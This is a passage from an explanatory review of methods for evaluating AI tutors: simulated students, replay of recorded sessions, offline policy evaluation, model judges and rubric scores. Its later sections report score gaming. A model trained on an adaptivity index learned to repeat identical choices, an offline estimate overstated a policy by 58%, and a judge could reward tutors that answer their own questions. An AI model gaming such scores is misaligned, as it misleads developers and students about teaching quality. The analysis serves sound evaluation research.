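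The responsiveness score is seriously limited as a measure of realism because it rewards the simulator for reaching the correct answer, whatever the real student would have done. In mathematics, StudentSim reached the correct answer after 88% of Socratic hints. If real students did so after 60%, a simulator that matched them would be more realistic but would score lower. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so there were no real responses to compare. Yang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that educators often assess what a learner can reach with help, and that collecting each student's response to every kind of guidance would be expensive. Their score shows that a simulated student is teachable, but not that it is as hard to teach as the real one.

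They also used the simulator to train a chess tutor. Competitive players rated its explanations above those of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and 91% of its explanations were free of serious factual errors, compared with 72% for the other tutor. But only the first tutor was also rewarded for describing the board accurately and using a preferred teaching style, so the simulated student may not account for all of the difference. The players judged the explanations and did not test whether anyone's chess improved.

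*ParaStudent* compares simulated responses to feedback with real ones. A language model judged whether each sentence of the Berkeley tutor's feedback had influenced the student's next submission and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. The researchers then tested how well the simulators predicted which students would apply feedback well. Given one student above the median for applying feedback and one at or below it, the better fine-tuned simulator scored the first higher about 80% of the time. Prompted models did so 51% to 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

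That is the best evidence here that a simulator can anticipate how real students respond to help. But the students differed in ability and in the problems they were solving, as well as in the feedback they received, so a simulator could reach 80% by identifying struggling students from their earlier submissions, without being able to predict which of two messages would help the same student more.

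*BEAGLE* partly assumes the effect of tutoring. Its simulated students cannot learn a blocked concept through practice and need a hint about it. An experiment with these students would therefore always find that a tutor who withholds such hints teaches them nothing about the concept, even if real students would eventually work it out.

### How simulator flaws bias the two scores

Adak and colleagues list five ways an unrealistic simulated student can distort the evaluation of a tutor. The table shows the likely direction of the distortion for each kind of score.

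| Flaw in the simulated student | Compliance score | Simulated learning score |
|---|---|---|
| **False confusion:** it professes a misunderstanding that it does not have | Too high if it announces its confusion clearly, because the tutor can easily tell which rule applies; too low if it stays stuck for no reason and draws out the answer | Too high, if the confusion clears up after almost any reply |
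| **Leaked competence:** it uses knowledge or answers that the student should lack | Too high for limits on help, because it seldom needs any | Usually too high, because it solves problems the tutor has not prepared it for |
| **Leaked profile:** the description of the student dictates its replies | Too high for challenge alignment, because its level is obvious | Too high for tutors that personalise their help |
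| **Shared biases:** the same or related models play the student and judge the result | Too high for tutors whose style those models favour; no effect from the judge if code does the check | Too high for the same tutors |
| **Wrong learning dynamics:** it persists, seeks help or learns unlike a real student | Too high if it is unusually cooperative | Too high or too low, depending on how much it learns from help |

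Adak and colleagues conclude that each flaw makes the tutor look better than it is. This is usually true, but a flaw can also make the tutor look worse. In MathDial, human teachers gave away parts of the solution more often in dialogues they rated untypical, which were also longer and less successful. An AI tutor could likewise break a rule against giving answers because the simulated student was stuck in a way that no real student would be. Leaked competence can also lower the measured learning gain if the simulated student does so well on the pre-test that it has little room to improve.

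When a school uses simulated students to compare two tutors, a flaw in the simulation matters most if it affects the tutors differently. A simulated student that corrects itself after any reply mainly helps the worse tutor, so the two look more alike than they are. A judge can also reverse the ranking by favouring a tutor that writes the way it does.

Researchers can test for some of these flaws with little effort by keeping the answer out of the simulated student's instructions, changing profile details that should not affect how it does mathematics, and repeating the evaluation with a judge model from another company. They need records of real students to check whether the simulated student learns as they do.

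### Which uses the evidence supports

Defenders of simulation can reply that a simulated student need only be good enough for its purpose. Yuan and colleagues distinguish simulators of performance, of learning, and of human traits such as motivation and emotion. A developer needs only realistic rates of success and error to estimate how hard a quiz question is, but training an adaptive tutor requires a simulated student that changes realistically during teaching. Adak and colleagues similarly note that a simulator that can rank questions by difficulty may be useless for evaluating Socratic tutoring.

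Even a crude simulated student can expose a tutor's rule violations. Finding no violations is weaker evidence that the tutor follows its rules, because teachers described the simulated students as unusually willing to keep trying. Before concluding that a tutor rarely breaks its rules, developers should test it with simulated students who type "idk", demand the answer or stop replying.

The evidence also supports using a simulator like *ParaStudent*'s for triage, in which instructors first review the feedback that simulated students ignore or misapply. A mistaken prediction would waste a few minutes of an instructor's time. So far the evidence covers one course and one tutor, with a simulator fine-tuned on that course's records. A prompted model that predicts successful uptake little better than chance would not be much use for triage.

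The 79% rating suggests that even an old simulator can give teachers a passable practice lesson, but they would get little practice with the students who most need skilled teaching, such as those who get upset or give up.

None of these comparisons justifies ranking tutors by simulated learning. To justify that, researchers would have to show that a simulator predicts the difference in what real students learn from two ways of teaching. The Berkeley course would be a good place to test this. Its tutor could randomly send one of two kinds of feedback after a failed submission, and the simulator could predict which would lead to better results when students work on a later problem without help. Correct predictions across many such comparisons would be good reason to trust the simulator on similar feedback for similar students.

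## Replaying recorded tutoring moments

In a replay test, an evaluator returns a tutor to a moment in a recorded session and checks what it does. The recording contains mistakes that a real student made rather than ones generated by a simulated student. The evaluator can rerun the whole log, ask the tutor for one new reply, or continue the session with a simulated student.

### Rerun, reply or continue

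To replay a log, the evaluator gives the tutor the same student messages in the same order and checks whether it makes the same decisions. Before each decision, the evaluator restores the original conversation up to that point, so that one different reply does not affect later decisions. If ordinary code makes the decisions, as in Kadir's rule-governed tutor, they should all match. A mismatch means that someone has changed the code or that the log lacks something the code used.

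A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its decisions can vary when the same moment is replayed. If it repeats the decision at each turn 95% of the time, independently of the other turns, it will reproduce a 20-turn session only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Replaying sessions helps developers investigate a complaint or find out what an update changed. It doesn't test the quality of the tutoring, because a tutor that repeats its old mistakes also matches the log.

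Researchers can compare tutors by giving each one the same recorded session up to a chosen point and asking for the next reply, as Ahtisham and colleagues did with their 150 chemistry moments. Everything the tutors read is real, and any number of them can answer the same student. But a single reply can be hard to judge, because a question like "What do you know about averages?" might begin a well-planned explanation or a series of questions that doesn't help the student.

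Continuing the session shows more of the tutor's strategy, but the real student is no longer available, so a person or a program has to supply the student's replies.

### How TutorMoments works

TutorMoments, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in August 2026, continues recorded tutoring sessions with a simulated student. It draws on transcripts of 462 sessions, almost all in mathematics, between 198 American students in grades 2 to 7 and 173 human tutors. The sessions averaged 54 minutes and 384 turns.

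Zhang and colleagues recruited 27 experienced teachers, who marked 1,536 moments in 122 of the transcripts. For each moment, an average of 3.5 teachers described in their own words the situation, what the tutor did and how well it worked. A majority of the teachers judged that 738 moments called for scaffolding and 260 for rigour, meaning more demanding thinking, such as explaining a correct answer. The test uses all 260 rigour moments and 260 randomly chosen scaffolding moments.

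Ai2's announcement of the test, *TutorMoments* (2026), gives an example of a replay. In the recorded session, a human tutor asked what 4/4 means, and the student just repeated "four fourths". The tutor then stated the rule that the same number over the same number equals 1, and the student answered 2/2, 3/3 and 4/4 correctly. In the replay, a language model took over before the tutor stated the rule. It asked what you have if you cut a pizza into four pieces and keep all four. The simulated student suggested it was one whole, and the model moved on to 5/5.

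Each replay has three messages from the tutor and two from the student. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student, following a description of how the real student behaved up to the point where the replay begins, including any misconceptions. It also receives the full original transcript, including the part after that point. The researchers hoped this would help it hold on to the student's misconceptions. They call it an "oracle student" because it has information the tutor lacks.

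The researchers tested seven language models as tutors, each with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model to use everything it knows about great tutoring. In the "evaluation-aware" prompt, they explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-scaffolding and pushing for rigour, and told the model to scaffold when the content is hard for the student and push when the student has mastered the basics.

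### Scoring a replay

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes what the tutor did, much as the teachers described the human tutors. The scoring software splits the description into single actions and uses them to decide whether the tutor scaffolded, pushed for rigour or over-scaffolded. Three scores follow:

*S* = scaffolding moments where the tutor scaffolded without over-scaffolding ÷ 260

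*R* = rigour moments where the tutor pushed for rigour without over-scaffolding ÷ 260

*O* = all moments where the tutor avoided over-scaffolding ÷ 520

A tutor that never helps gets 0 for *S*, so it can't score well just by withholding help. But a tutor can scaffold and push in the same replay without losing points. If it gave a small hint and asked for an explanation every time, it could score 1 on all three measures without distinguishing between the moments.

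To detect this, Zhang and colleagues sorted the tutors' actions into 13 categories and compared the mix of actions at the two types of moment. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

*D* = Σ *P*(*i*) ln[*P*(*i*) ÷ *Q*(*i*)]

*P*(*i*) is action *i*'s share of the tutor's actions at rigour moments, and *Q*(*i*) is its share at scaffolding moments. If every action has the same share at both, *D* is 0. If requests for an explanation make up half of a tutor's actions at rigour moments and a quarter at scaffolding moments, and all other actions are grouped into one category, *D* is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.14.

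### What the models did

In each cell of this table, the score with the plain prompt comes first and the score with the evaluation-aware prompt second.

| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding (*S*) | Appropriate rigour (*R*) | Avoids over-scaffolding (*O*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 → 0.858 | 0.208 → 0.831 | 0.462 → 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 → 0.831 | 0.085 → 0.792 | 0.437 → 0.913 |
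| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 → 0.712 | 0.088 → 0.492 | 0.379 → 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 → 0.896 | 0.223 → 0.712 | 0.546 → 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.646 | 0.598 → 0.817 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.269 → 0.773 | 0.046 → 0.531 | 0.173 → 0.665 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.181 → 0.738 | 0.023 → 0.404 | 0.188 → 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

With the plain prompt, even the best model pushed appropriately at fewer than a quarter of the rigour moments. The evaluation-aware prompt, which describes what the test scores, improved every score. That is useful for developers because adding a paragraph to a prompt takes little work. But the improved scores show how well a model follows a policy that someone has explained to it, so only the plain prompt shows how it tutors by default.

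A model's score can rise without the model getting better at telling the moments apart. Claude Opus 4.8's rigour score quadrupled, but its divergence hardly changed, from 0.182 to 0.181, so it seems to have changed how it taught at both types of moment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower for rigour, but its divergence rose from 0.132 to 0.345, so it adapted more to the moment. The human tutors' divergence was 0.177.

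The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the test concentrates on human tutors' lapses. The human tutors' low scores therefore don't show that the models teach better, and Ai2 warns against reading the comparison as a win for AI.

### How far to trust the scores

On held-out transcripts, the scorer's F1 against the teachers' descriptions was 0.93 for scaffolding and 0.64 for rigour. It detected 55% of the pushes for rigour that teachers had described. If it missed the same share in the replays, a tutor that pushed at every rigour moment would score about 0.55, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.83. The scorer therefore probably detects a model's pushes more easily than a human's. Prompted models mostly pushed by asking students to explain their answers, whereas human tutors more often stepped back and let the student work, which is easier to miss in a transcript.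 If the scorer does miss more of the human tutors' pushes, their score of 0.182 for rigour is too low.

For over-scaffolding, F1 was 0.70 when the researchers counted every moment that at least one teacher had flagged, and 0.50 when they required two teachers. The labels are also uncertain, since all the teachers judging a moment agreed only about two-thirds of the time. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is the better tutor, but the gap between 0.046 and 0.531 for GPT 5.5 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

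The simulated student is a more serious limitation. In pilot runs, Zhang and colleagues found that even simulated students with access to the whole transcript tended to show "unnaturally successful learning behaviors", so the researchers treat the student as a placeholder and score only the tutor's actions.

This doesn't remove the student's influence, because the tutor's second and third messages respond to what the student says. A student who understands the pizza example right away makes it easy for the tutor to ask for more, and the tutor never has to decide what to do after a third failed hint. So the scores may be too high for tutors that handle quick success well and persistent confusion badly.

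TutorMoments scores whether a tutor's next few moves fit most teachers' judgment of the situation. It is a better compliance measure than a rule that applies the same way to every student. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether students learn more from tutors that score well.

### The missing counterfactual

After the human tutor stated the rule about fractions, the student answered "One?" for 2/2. The log contains only the student's response to the human tutor, so we don't know what the same student would have said about the pizza. The student's later test score also came after the human tutor's teaching, so it doesn't show how the student would have scored with a different tutor.

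A simulated student's response is a guess at how the recorded student would have responded to the new tutor. Offline policy evaluation, also called off-policy evaluation, uses the results of other real students instead. If the old tutor sometimes gave a hint and sometimes didn't in the same situation, some students in the log received what the new tutor would have given, and their results can be used to estimate how the new policy would have done.

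Suppose the old tutor gave a hint at random with probability 0.8, and the new tutor would do so with probability 0.2. Each student then takes an unaided test. Importance weighting gives each student a weight equal to the new tutor's probability of taking the action the student received (hint or no hint), divided by the old tutor's probability of taking it.

| | Students in the log | Passed the test | Weight |
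|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 80 | 50% | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 |
| No hint | 20 | 60% | 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 |

The old tutor's pass rate was 52%, and the new tutor's estimated pass rate is (80 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 20 × 4 × 0.6) ÷ 100, or 58%. Unlike a simulation, this calculation doesn't require a theory of how hints affect learning.

Replaying recorded moments requires that the old tutor's choices were random or depended only on things in the log. If it withheld hints from students who sounded confident, and nobody recorded their confidence, the 60% may reflect those students' skill. The old tutor must also have sometimes done what the new one would do, because a log from a tutor that always gave hints has no data on students who went without them.

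### Ten decisions in a row

The weights multiply across the decisions in a session, so ten turns in a row without a hint have a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The old tutor would produce such a session about once in ten million times, and the new tutor 11% of the time.

Suppose a log of 10,000 sessions included one of these, and the student passed. That session alone would add about 105 to the estimated pass rate, although a true pass rate cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but this one student then determines almost all of it. A common rule of thumb divides the number of sessions by the average squared weight to estimate how many ordinary sessions would be equally informative. By this rule, 10,000 sessions are equivalent to about 3,100 ordinary ones if each has one decision, but to less than one if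 each has ten.

Importance weighting is unbiased, so its estimates would be right on average across many logs, but a typical estimate can still be badly wrong. In this example, 38% of the new tutor's sessions would have nine or ten turns without a hint, but a log of 10,000 sessions from the old tutor has a 96% chance of containing no such session. If every student passes whatever the tutor does, both tutors should score 1, but the new tutor's estimate averages only 0.62 across the logs that contain no such session. The few remaining logs give estimates far above 1, which bring the overall average back to 1.

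This helps explain why importance sampling, the usual name for this method, can rank the worse of two policies higher more often than not, a result the education researcher Doroudi reports in *Where's The Reward?* from earlier work with colleagues. Doroudi also estimates that if a tutor chooses between a worked example and a problem 20 times in a session, an evaluation may take more than 2²⁰ students, about a million. With 50 choices, it would take more than 2⁵⁰, far more than the world's population.

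### A fractions game with six decisions

The method can work when sessions are short and the old policy was random. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues used it to improve Refraction, a puzzle game in which players split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. The software chose the next concept at six points in the game. For about six weeks it chose at random among the permitted concepts, which produced a log of 11,300 players in which the probability of each choice was known.

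A reward can depend only on earlier decisions, so the researchers reduced the problem of large weights by leaving later decisions out of the calculation. For example, the reward after the second concept needs two weights multiplied together instead of six. They also tested each policy on data from a different period than the one used to develop it, because the mix of players changed over time, for instance during school holidays.

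They then ran four policies in the live game, with 500 players each. The adaptive policy that had looked best offline earned 32% more reward than either random choice or the order the game's designers had chosen. All four results fell within the ranges the offline method had predicted. The designers' order did no better than random, so the evaluation showed something expert judgment had missed.

This is good evidence that offline evaluation can predict what real people will do. But the reward was the number of concepts a player completed, with a test level at the end. Mandel and colleagues argue that players need some mastery to finish a concept and can't learn from a game they have quit, though they acknowledge that players can get through most levels by trial and error. The 32% is therefore an improvement in progress through the game, and players may or may not have learned more about fractions.

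### Rewards that logs contain

Many tutoring decisions are simpler than choosing a sequence of concepts. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used offline evaluation to assess 43,000 hints and other forms of help that an online system could give after a wrong answer. Treating each wrong answer as a separate decision avoids multiplying the weights, but it can miss effects that build up over a session, such as a student learning to wait for hints.

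Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, also treat each decision separately. They used four large sets of logs, the biggest with 100,000 students, to find policies for choosing the difficulty of the next exercise. A wrong answer earns no reward, and a right answer earns more if the exercise is harder. On average, an exercise of difficulty *a* therefore earns

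(*a* − difficulty of the easiest exercise) × P(correct)

They call this "calibrated success" and state that it does not directly measure learning gains. It is closer to a measure of challenge alignment, but the level of challenge it rewards most depends partly on the easiest exercise in the collection, which has nothing to do with how the student learns. Under their model, the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*a* − *x*)), where *a* is the exercise's difficulty and *x* is the student's ability. For a student with an ability of 0, the reward is highest at a 67% chance of success if the easiest exercise has a difficulty of −3.7, as in one of their datasets, and at 47% if it has a difficulty of −1.756, as in another.

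The logs also came from systems that didn't choose at random, so Girard and colleagues had to estimate the old policy's probabilities. Some students may have chosen their own exercises based on things they knew about themselves that aren't in the log. The later parts of the logs include only students who kept going, who may be unusually able or motivated. The researchers reweight the data to give each stage the same mix of estimated ability, but this can't correct for differences in motivation.

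Using a real test score as the reward would bring an evaluation closer to measuring learning. But the test comes after every decision in the course, so the evaluation again has to multiply the weights for all of those decisions. *HOPE* (2023), a method tested on an intelligent tutoring system and on sepsis treatment, tries to avoid this by reconstructing immediate rewards before it applies the weights.

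Rewards recorded during a tutoring session can be a poor measure of learning. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (2023) compared them with students' improvement between two exams, using five years of data from an intelligent tutoring system. The correlation was weak in all five years, so even a perfect estimate of a session's reward would have been a poor predictor of which students improved.

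### Predicting the missing responses

Using a model to predict how students would respond avoids the huge weights, but the estimate then depends on the model. In an example Doroudi gives from a fractions tutor, researchers fitted a model to old data, used it to design an adaptive policy, and simulated that policy with the same model. The simulation predicted an average post-test score of 9.1 out of 16, against 5.9 for a fixed curriculum. Real students averaged 4.9 with the adaptive policy and 5.5 with the fixed one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

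Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill developed the *Robust Evaluation Matrix* to catch such mistakes. It simulates each policy with several student models, including some not used to design the policy. For the fractions tutor, the adaptive policy's advantage fell from 3.2 points to 0.5 with a second model, and with a third the policy was 1.3 points behind.

The team used this check to choose a policy for another experiment. The check consistently favoured the new policy, but students averaged 7.97 with it and 8.12 with the fixed curriculum. According to Doroudi, the models had not adequately accounted for differences between the new and earlier students or for the time each problem takes. The policy began with the problems that earlier students had finished fastest, but these may take longer at the start of a course than they did for students who had already practised.

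Other researchers have had mixed results. Doroudi reviewed 27 studies that tested a data-driven teaching sequence against an alternative on real students. Fourteen found a significant advantage for the data-driven sequence, but seven of those compared it only with a random order or another data-driven sequence. Nine found no significant difference.

A "doubly robust" estimate, which Girard and colleagues also use, combines weighting and prediction. It starts with the model's prediction and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged data. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. But the correction still uses the same weights, so it is least reliable when the new tutor behaves very differently from the old one.

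### A 58% advantage that wasn't real

A student project at Stanford shows how an offline evaluation can produce an impressive but false result. Bora's *Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* trained several policies on 503 logged conversations between human tutors and language learners. Each policy chose among eight moves, such as asking a follow-up question or giving an example. To estimate how well each policy would perform, a program learned from the log to predict the total future reward after each move.

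The reward measured engagement. A reply from the student earned 1 point, with an extra half point at 5, 15 and 30 words, and very short replies or silence lost points. With later rewards discounted slightly, the human tutors averaged 26.55 per conversation. Two of the trained policies scored close to this, at 24.30 and 24.72. A third had an estimated score of 41.97, 58% above the human tutors' average.

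Bora concluded that the gain was an estimation error. The policy picks whichever move has the highest predicted reward. Predictions for rare moves are unreliable, so the highest prediction is often an overestimate. One rare move, correcting an error, appeared only 22 times in 10,222 tutor turns.

The project offers three pieces of evidence for this. The policy's overall mix of moves differed from the human tutors' by only about 11%, which seems too small a difference to produce a 58% gain. The policy's estimated reward fell from 42.34 to 22.34 as Bora made its choices more random. A policy that always asked a follow-up question, the most common move in the log, had a believable estimated reward of 26.17, so a lack of randomness doesn't by itself inflate the estimate.

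The evidence from randomness is weaker than Bora suggests, because an excellent policy would also get worse if its choices were random. The mix of moves isn't decisive either, since a tutor could make the same moves at much better times. A simple calculation is more persuasive. A reply can earn at most 2.5 points, and an average conversation has about 20 tutor turns, so the maximum is about 46 after the discount. To reach 41.97, the tutor would need replies of 30 words or more to almost every message, or much longer conversations. In the log, replies to follow-up questions averaged fewer than 18 words.

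Even a correct estimate would not have measured learning, as Bora acknowledges, because a student who writes 30 words full of errors gets the same score as one who writes 30 correct words. The policy that only asks follow-up questions also matched the human tutors. Similarly, the simplest alternative to StratL got the highest PF Score by always asking for the next step.

### Logs from tutors that write their own replies

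Language-model tutors make the problem of overlap worse. To weight a session exactly, an evaluator needs the probability that the old tutor would have written the new tutor's message. Two tutors rarely write the same sentence, so almost no session in the log would be usable. Bora avoided this by sorting messages into eight types by keyword. Sessions then overlap, but the estimate treats all messages of the same type as equal. "An average lies between the two values" and "Think about the masses" are both hints, but only one is likely to help the chemistry student.

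Randomising feedback, suggested earlier as a way to test simulators, would also make future logs more useful. If a tutor chose at random between two fixed hints at one point in each session and recorded the probability of choosing each, researchers could compare the hints fairly using students' scores on a later unaided test.

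## Expert ratings, model judges and training on the score

An experienced teacher can read a message that was never sent and judge whether it is good tutoring, although logs can't show how a student would have responded to it. More than half of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded stop at this kind of evidence. Some developers also train tutors to earn higher ratings, often from a language model used in place of a teacher. Both evaluation and training depend on raters being able to recognise teaching that works. Training also depends on a high score still indicating good teaching after the tutor has learned to raise it.

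### Raters can agree and be wrong

*Do we know a successful teacher when we see one?* (2011) reports three experiments in which judges rated human teachers whose ability to raise student achievement was already known. The judges agreed closely with one another but were poor at identifying the effective teachers. They evidently shared an idea of good teaching that did not predict results. Experts may be better at judging an AI tutor's written replies, but their agreement alone would not show that they are.

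Teachers and students can also value different things. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English. Teachers gave the AI's comments average ratings between 4 and 5, and students gave more likes than dislikes, but students did not reliably like the comments that teachers rated highly. The study didn't test students before and after the feedback, so it doesn't show whose opinion better predicted learning.

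A score can match human labels and still be of little use for predicting exam results. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* checked its scale of help against human annotations, then applied it to 14,637 replies that 203 students received in a university course on AI. When three later exam results were predicted from students' earlier achievement and their behaviour in the conversations, adding the level of help improved the predictions little. This is weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter, because more than 95% of the replies either explained or solved the task, and with so little variation even an important difference would be hard to detect.

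### Model judges and people

Paying teachers to read every transcript is too expensive, so researchers often use a model as the judge and compare a sample of its scores with scores from people, as Ai2 did for TutorMoments. A common check is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the people put the replies in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

Gai and colleagues tested programming tutors and found a correlation of 0.57 between the model judge's ratings and those of three teaching assistants across 200 replies. A fifth of these replies came from the version of the tutor that never saw the student's explanation. Some of the agreement probably comes from recognising this version's weaker replies, which is easier than telling a good reply from a slightly better one.

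*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a higher figure, 0.71, for agreement with people who had tutored mathematics. The correlation was 0.79 for how caring a reply was and 0.54 for how useful it was. The 0.54 figure is therefore more relevant to a developer who mainly wants useful replies.

Model judges can also make systematic mistakes. In an example from *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a tutor asked a probing question and answered it in the same message. The model judge rated the tutor higher for engaging the student than the human annotators did, apparently because the message contained a question. A tutor trained with this judge could learn to answer its own questions, leaving the student nothing to do.

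Tutors with similar human ratings can also teach differently. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes. Annotators had scored each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. Larger models' total scores came close to those of expert human tutors, but the models pressed students less for accuracy and reasoning and used a more varied vocabulary. Both pressing students in this way and using more varied vocabulary were associated with higher scores. Training a tutor to raise its total score might therefore lead it to ask students for their reasoning more often, or only to vary its vocabulary more.

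Experts should score a sample before they see the judge's scores. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos, then saw a model judge's scores and explanations and rated the videos again. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores also moved closer to the reference scores. But people who see the same suggestion tend to agree more even if the suggestion is wrong, and the study had no group that rated the videos twice without seeing the judge's scores and explanations.

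### An index of adaptivity

In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a score for how well a tutor adapts its teaching, trained a model to raise the score, and asked educators to rate the results.

Their Pedagogical Adaptivity Index applies to lesson plans, not conversations. The tutor reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it makes five decisions, each from a menu of four options:

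- how complex the content is
- what kind of thinking the task requires
- how much guidance the learner gets
- how the learner takes part, from receiving information to collaborating
- which approach to the subject the activity takes

The right choices depend on what the learner knows, their stage of learning, the setting, the subject and the level of the learning objective. The researchers used theories of learning to make tables that score each option from −1 to 1 under these conditions. A decision's score is the average of two or three table entries, and the index is the average of all 25 decision scores. The tutor also describes each choice in writing, but these descriptions do not affect the index.

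They first audited Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 invented learners. It averaged 0.29, while random choices would average about 0.18. It was weakest at adjusting the amount of guidance, where it beat random choice by only 0.04.

Gemini's weights are not public, so the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The training data covered 589 learners from the groups on which Gemini had done worst. Each learner's training example showed the highest-scoring option for every decision.

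Thirty-one educators then rated plans for 38 learners from 1 to 5. All had a degree in education and were enrolled in a graduate programme on AI and education. In the first round, they rated Gemini's plans for the 30 learners with the lowest index scores and the eight with the highest. Several weeks later, they rated plans for the same learners, with the trained model's plans replacing the 30 low-scoring ones. The other eight plans were unchanged and served as controls. The educators did not know about the index or which plans had changed.

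| Plans | Index, before → after | Educators' rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with the lowest index | 0.05 → 0.42 | 4.46 → 3.03 |
| 8 unmodified controls | 0.59, unchanged | 4.39 → 4.51 |

The small change in the controls' ratings was not statistically significant, so the educators had not simply become stricter.

In the first round, the educators rated the plans with the lowest and highest index scores about equally. These ratings were too uninformative to show whether the index was a bad measure from the start. Ninety per cent of them were a 4 or a 5, and the educators agreed with each other no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0). Alpha rose to 0.27 in the second round, when the plans differed more in quality. That is still low, but a drop of 1.43 points, averaged over 30 plans with several ratings each, is much too large to be noise.

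### Why repetition gets the highest score

A plan with two activities is enough to show what went wrong. Suppose a learner is at the stage of building a skill, and the objective is to apply knowledge. For the kind of thinking a task requires, the researchers' tables give these scores:

| Option | Score for the learner's stage | Score for the objective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a representation | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
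| Repeated practice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bridging to another context | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Connecting ideas | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If only this decision is counted, a plan with practice in both activities scores 0.75, and a plan with practice followed by bridging scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. In chemistry, the score would favour a second set of isotope problems over moving on to salt solutions, however well the student did on the first set.

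If the first activity works and the learner reaches the next stage, called competency development, the same tables give practice 0.25 and bridging 1. Practice followed by bridging then scores (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875, while practice twice scores 0.5. The index ranks these two plans in the wrong order because it scores every activity as if the learner were still at the original stage.

The general argument is just as simple. Let *s*(*d*, *x*) be the score of option *x* at decision *d* for a particular learner. Then

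index = Σ *s*(*d*, *x*) ÷ 25

with the sum running over all 25 decisions in the plan. An option has the same score in every activity, whatever the tutor chose before it. Take any plan, and replace one choice with the highest-scoring option for that decision. The index rises or stays the same. If this continues until no choice can be improved, all five activities can be identical, so no plan can beat one that repeats the best option for each decision.

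A varied plan can score as high as the repetitive one only where options tie. In the tables, for example, the two simplest levels of content both score 0.25 for a learner with a misconception and an objective of remembering or understanding. More accurate tables would change which option a tutor should repeat, but repetition would still get the highest score.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz argue that rubrics for AI tutors generally share this form. This is true of rubrics that score every message against the same fixed qualities and average the results, but less true of a rule like "attempt before hint", because whether a hint is acceptable changes once the student makes an attempt.

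### What the trained model did

The model trained by Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz repeated its choices across all five activities for every learner, including 200 who were not in the training data. Its adaptivity index for these new learners was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the untrained model. However, it no longer adapted the kind of thinking required, assigning repeated practice to all 200. The score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index rose because the scores for the other four decisions improved.

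The repetition was so complete partly because every training example already repeated the best options, and the model only had to imitate them. A tutor that had to find high-scoring plans by trial and error might have become this repetitive more slowly, or never fully. The proof identifies the highest-scoring plan but doesn't show how quickly a tutor will find it.

The researchers also trained four milder versions, each of which corrected only one kind of decision. The best of these scored 0.25, compared with 0.185 before training and 0.40 for the fully trained model. This comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that a tutor can get a high score only by repeating itself. Each milder version had only one decision in five to improve, so about a third of the full gain is a reasonable result.

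### Repetition or stock phrases?

The educators noticed the repetition. Two people classified the educators' answers about the weakest aspect of each plan. They found complaints about monotony in 19% to 25% of answers about a trained model's plan, and almost none in answers about the other plans. Educators who complained of monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from the others.

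But even 3.2 is far below the original 4.46, so either repetition also lowered the ratings from people who didn't mention it, or something else was wrong. The descriptions are a likely cause. The researchers had paired the training choices with a bank of 100 generic phrases, and the model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions from that bank word for word. In the original plans, 21% of the words in the descriptions also appeared in the account of the learner, compared with 3% in the trained model's plans. The educators may have marked the plans down because they no longer seemed written for a particular learner.

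The researchers acknowledge they can't separate the two explanations. A new study could do so by keeping the repetitive choices but having a model write a new description for each learner.

The change of model is another possible cause, because the original plans came from Gemini and the later ones from Qwen. No educator rated plans from the untrained Qwen. Its plans matched Gemini's on the index and on variety, but the index had not predicted the educators' ratings, so educators might still have rated the two models' plans differently.

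The index also depended on each learner's stage, which was largely missing from the learner descriptions. Neither model could reliably identify the stage, nor could a simple program trained to predict it from the text. Three of the five decisions depend partly on the stage, so part of what the audit counted as poor adaptation came from a flaw in the test.

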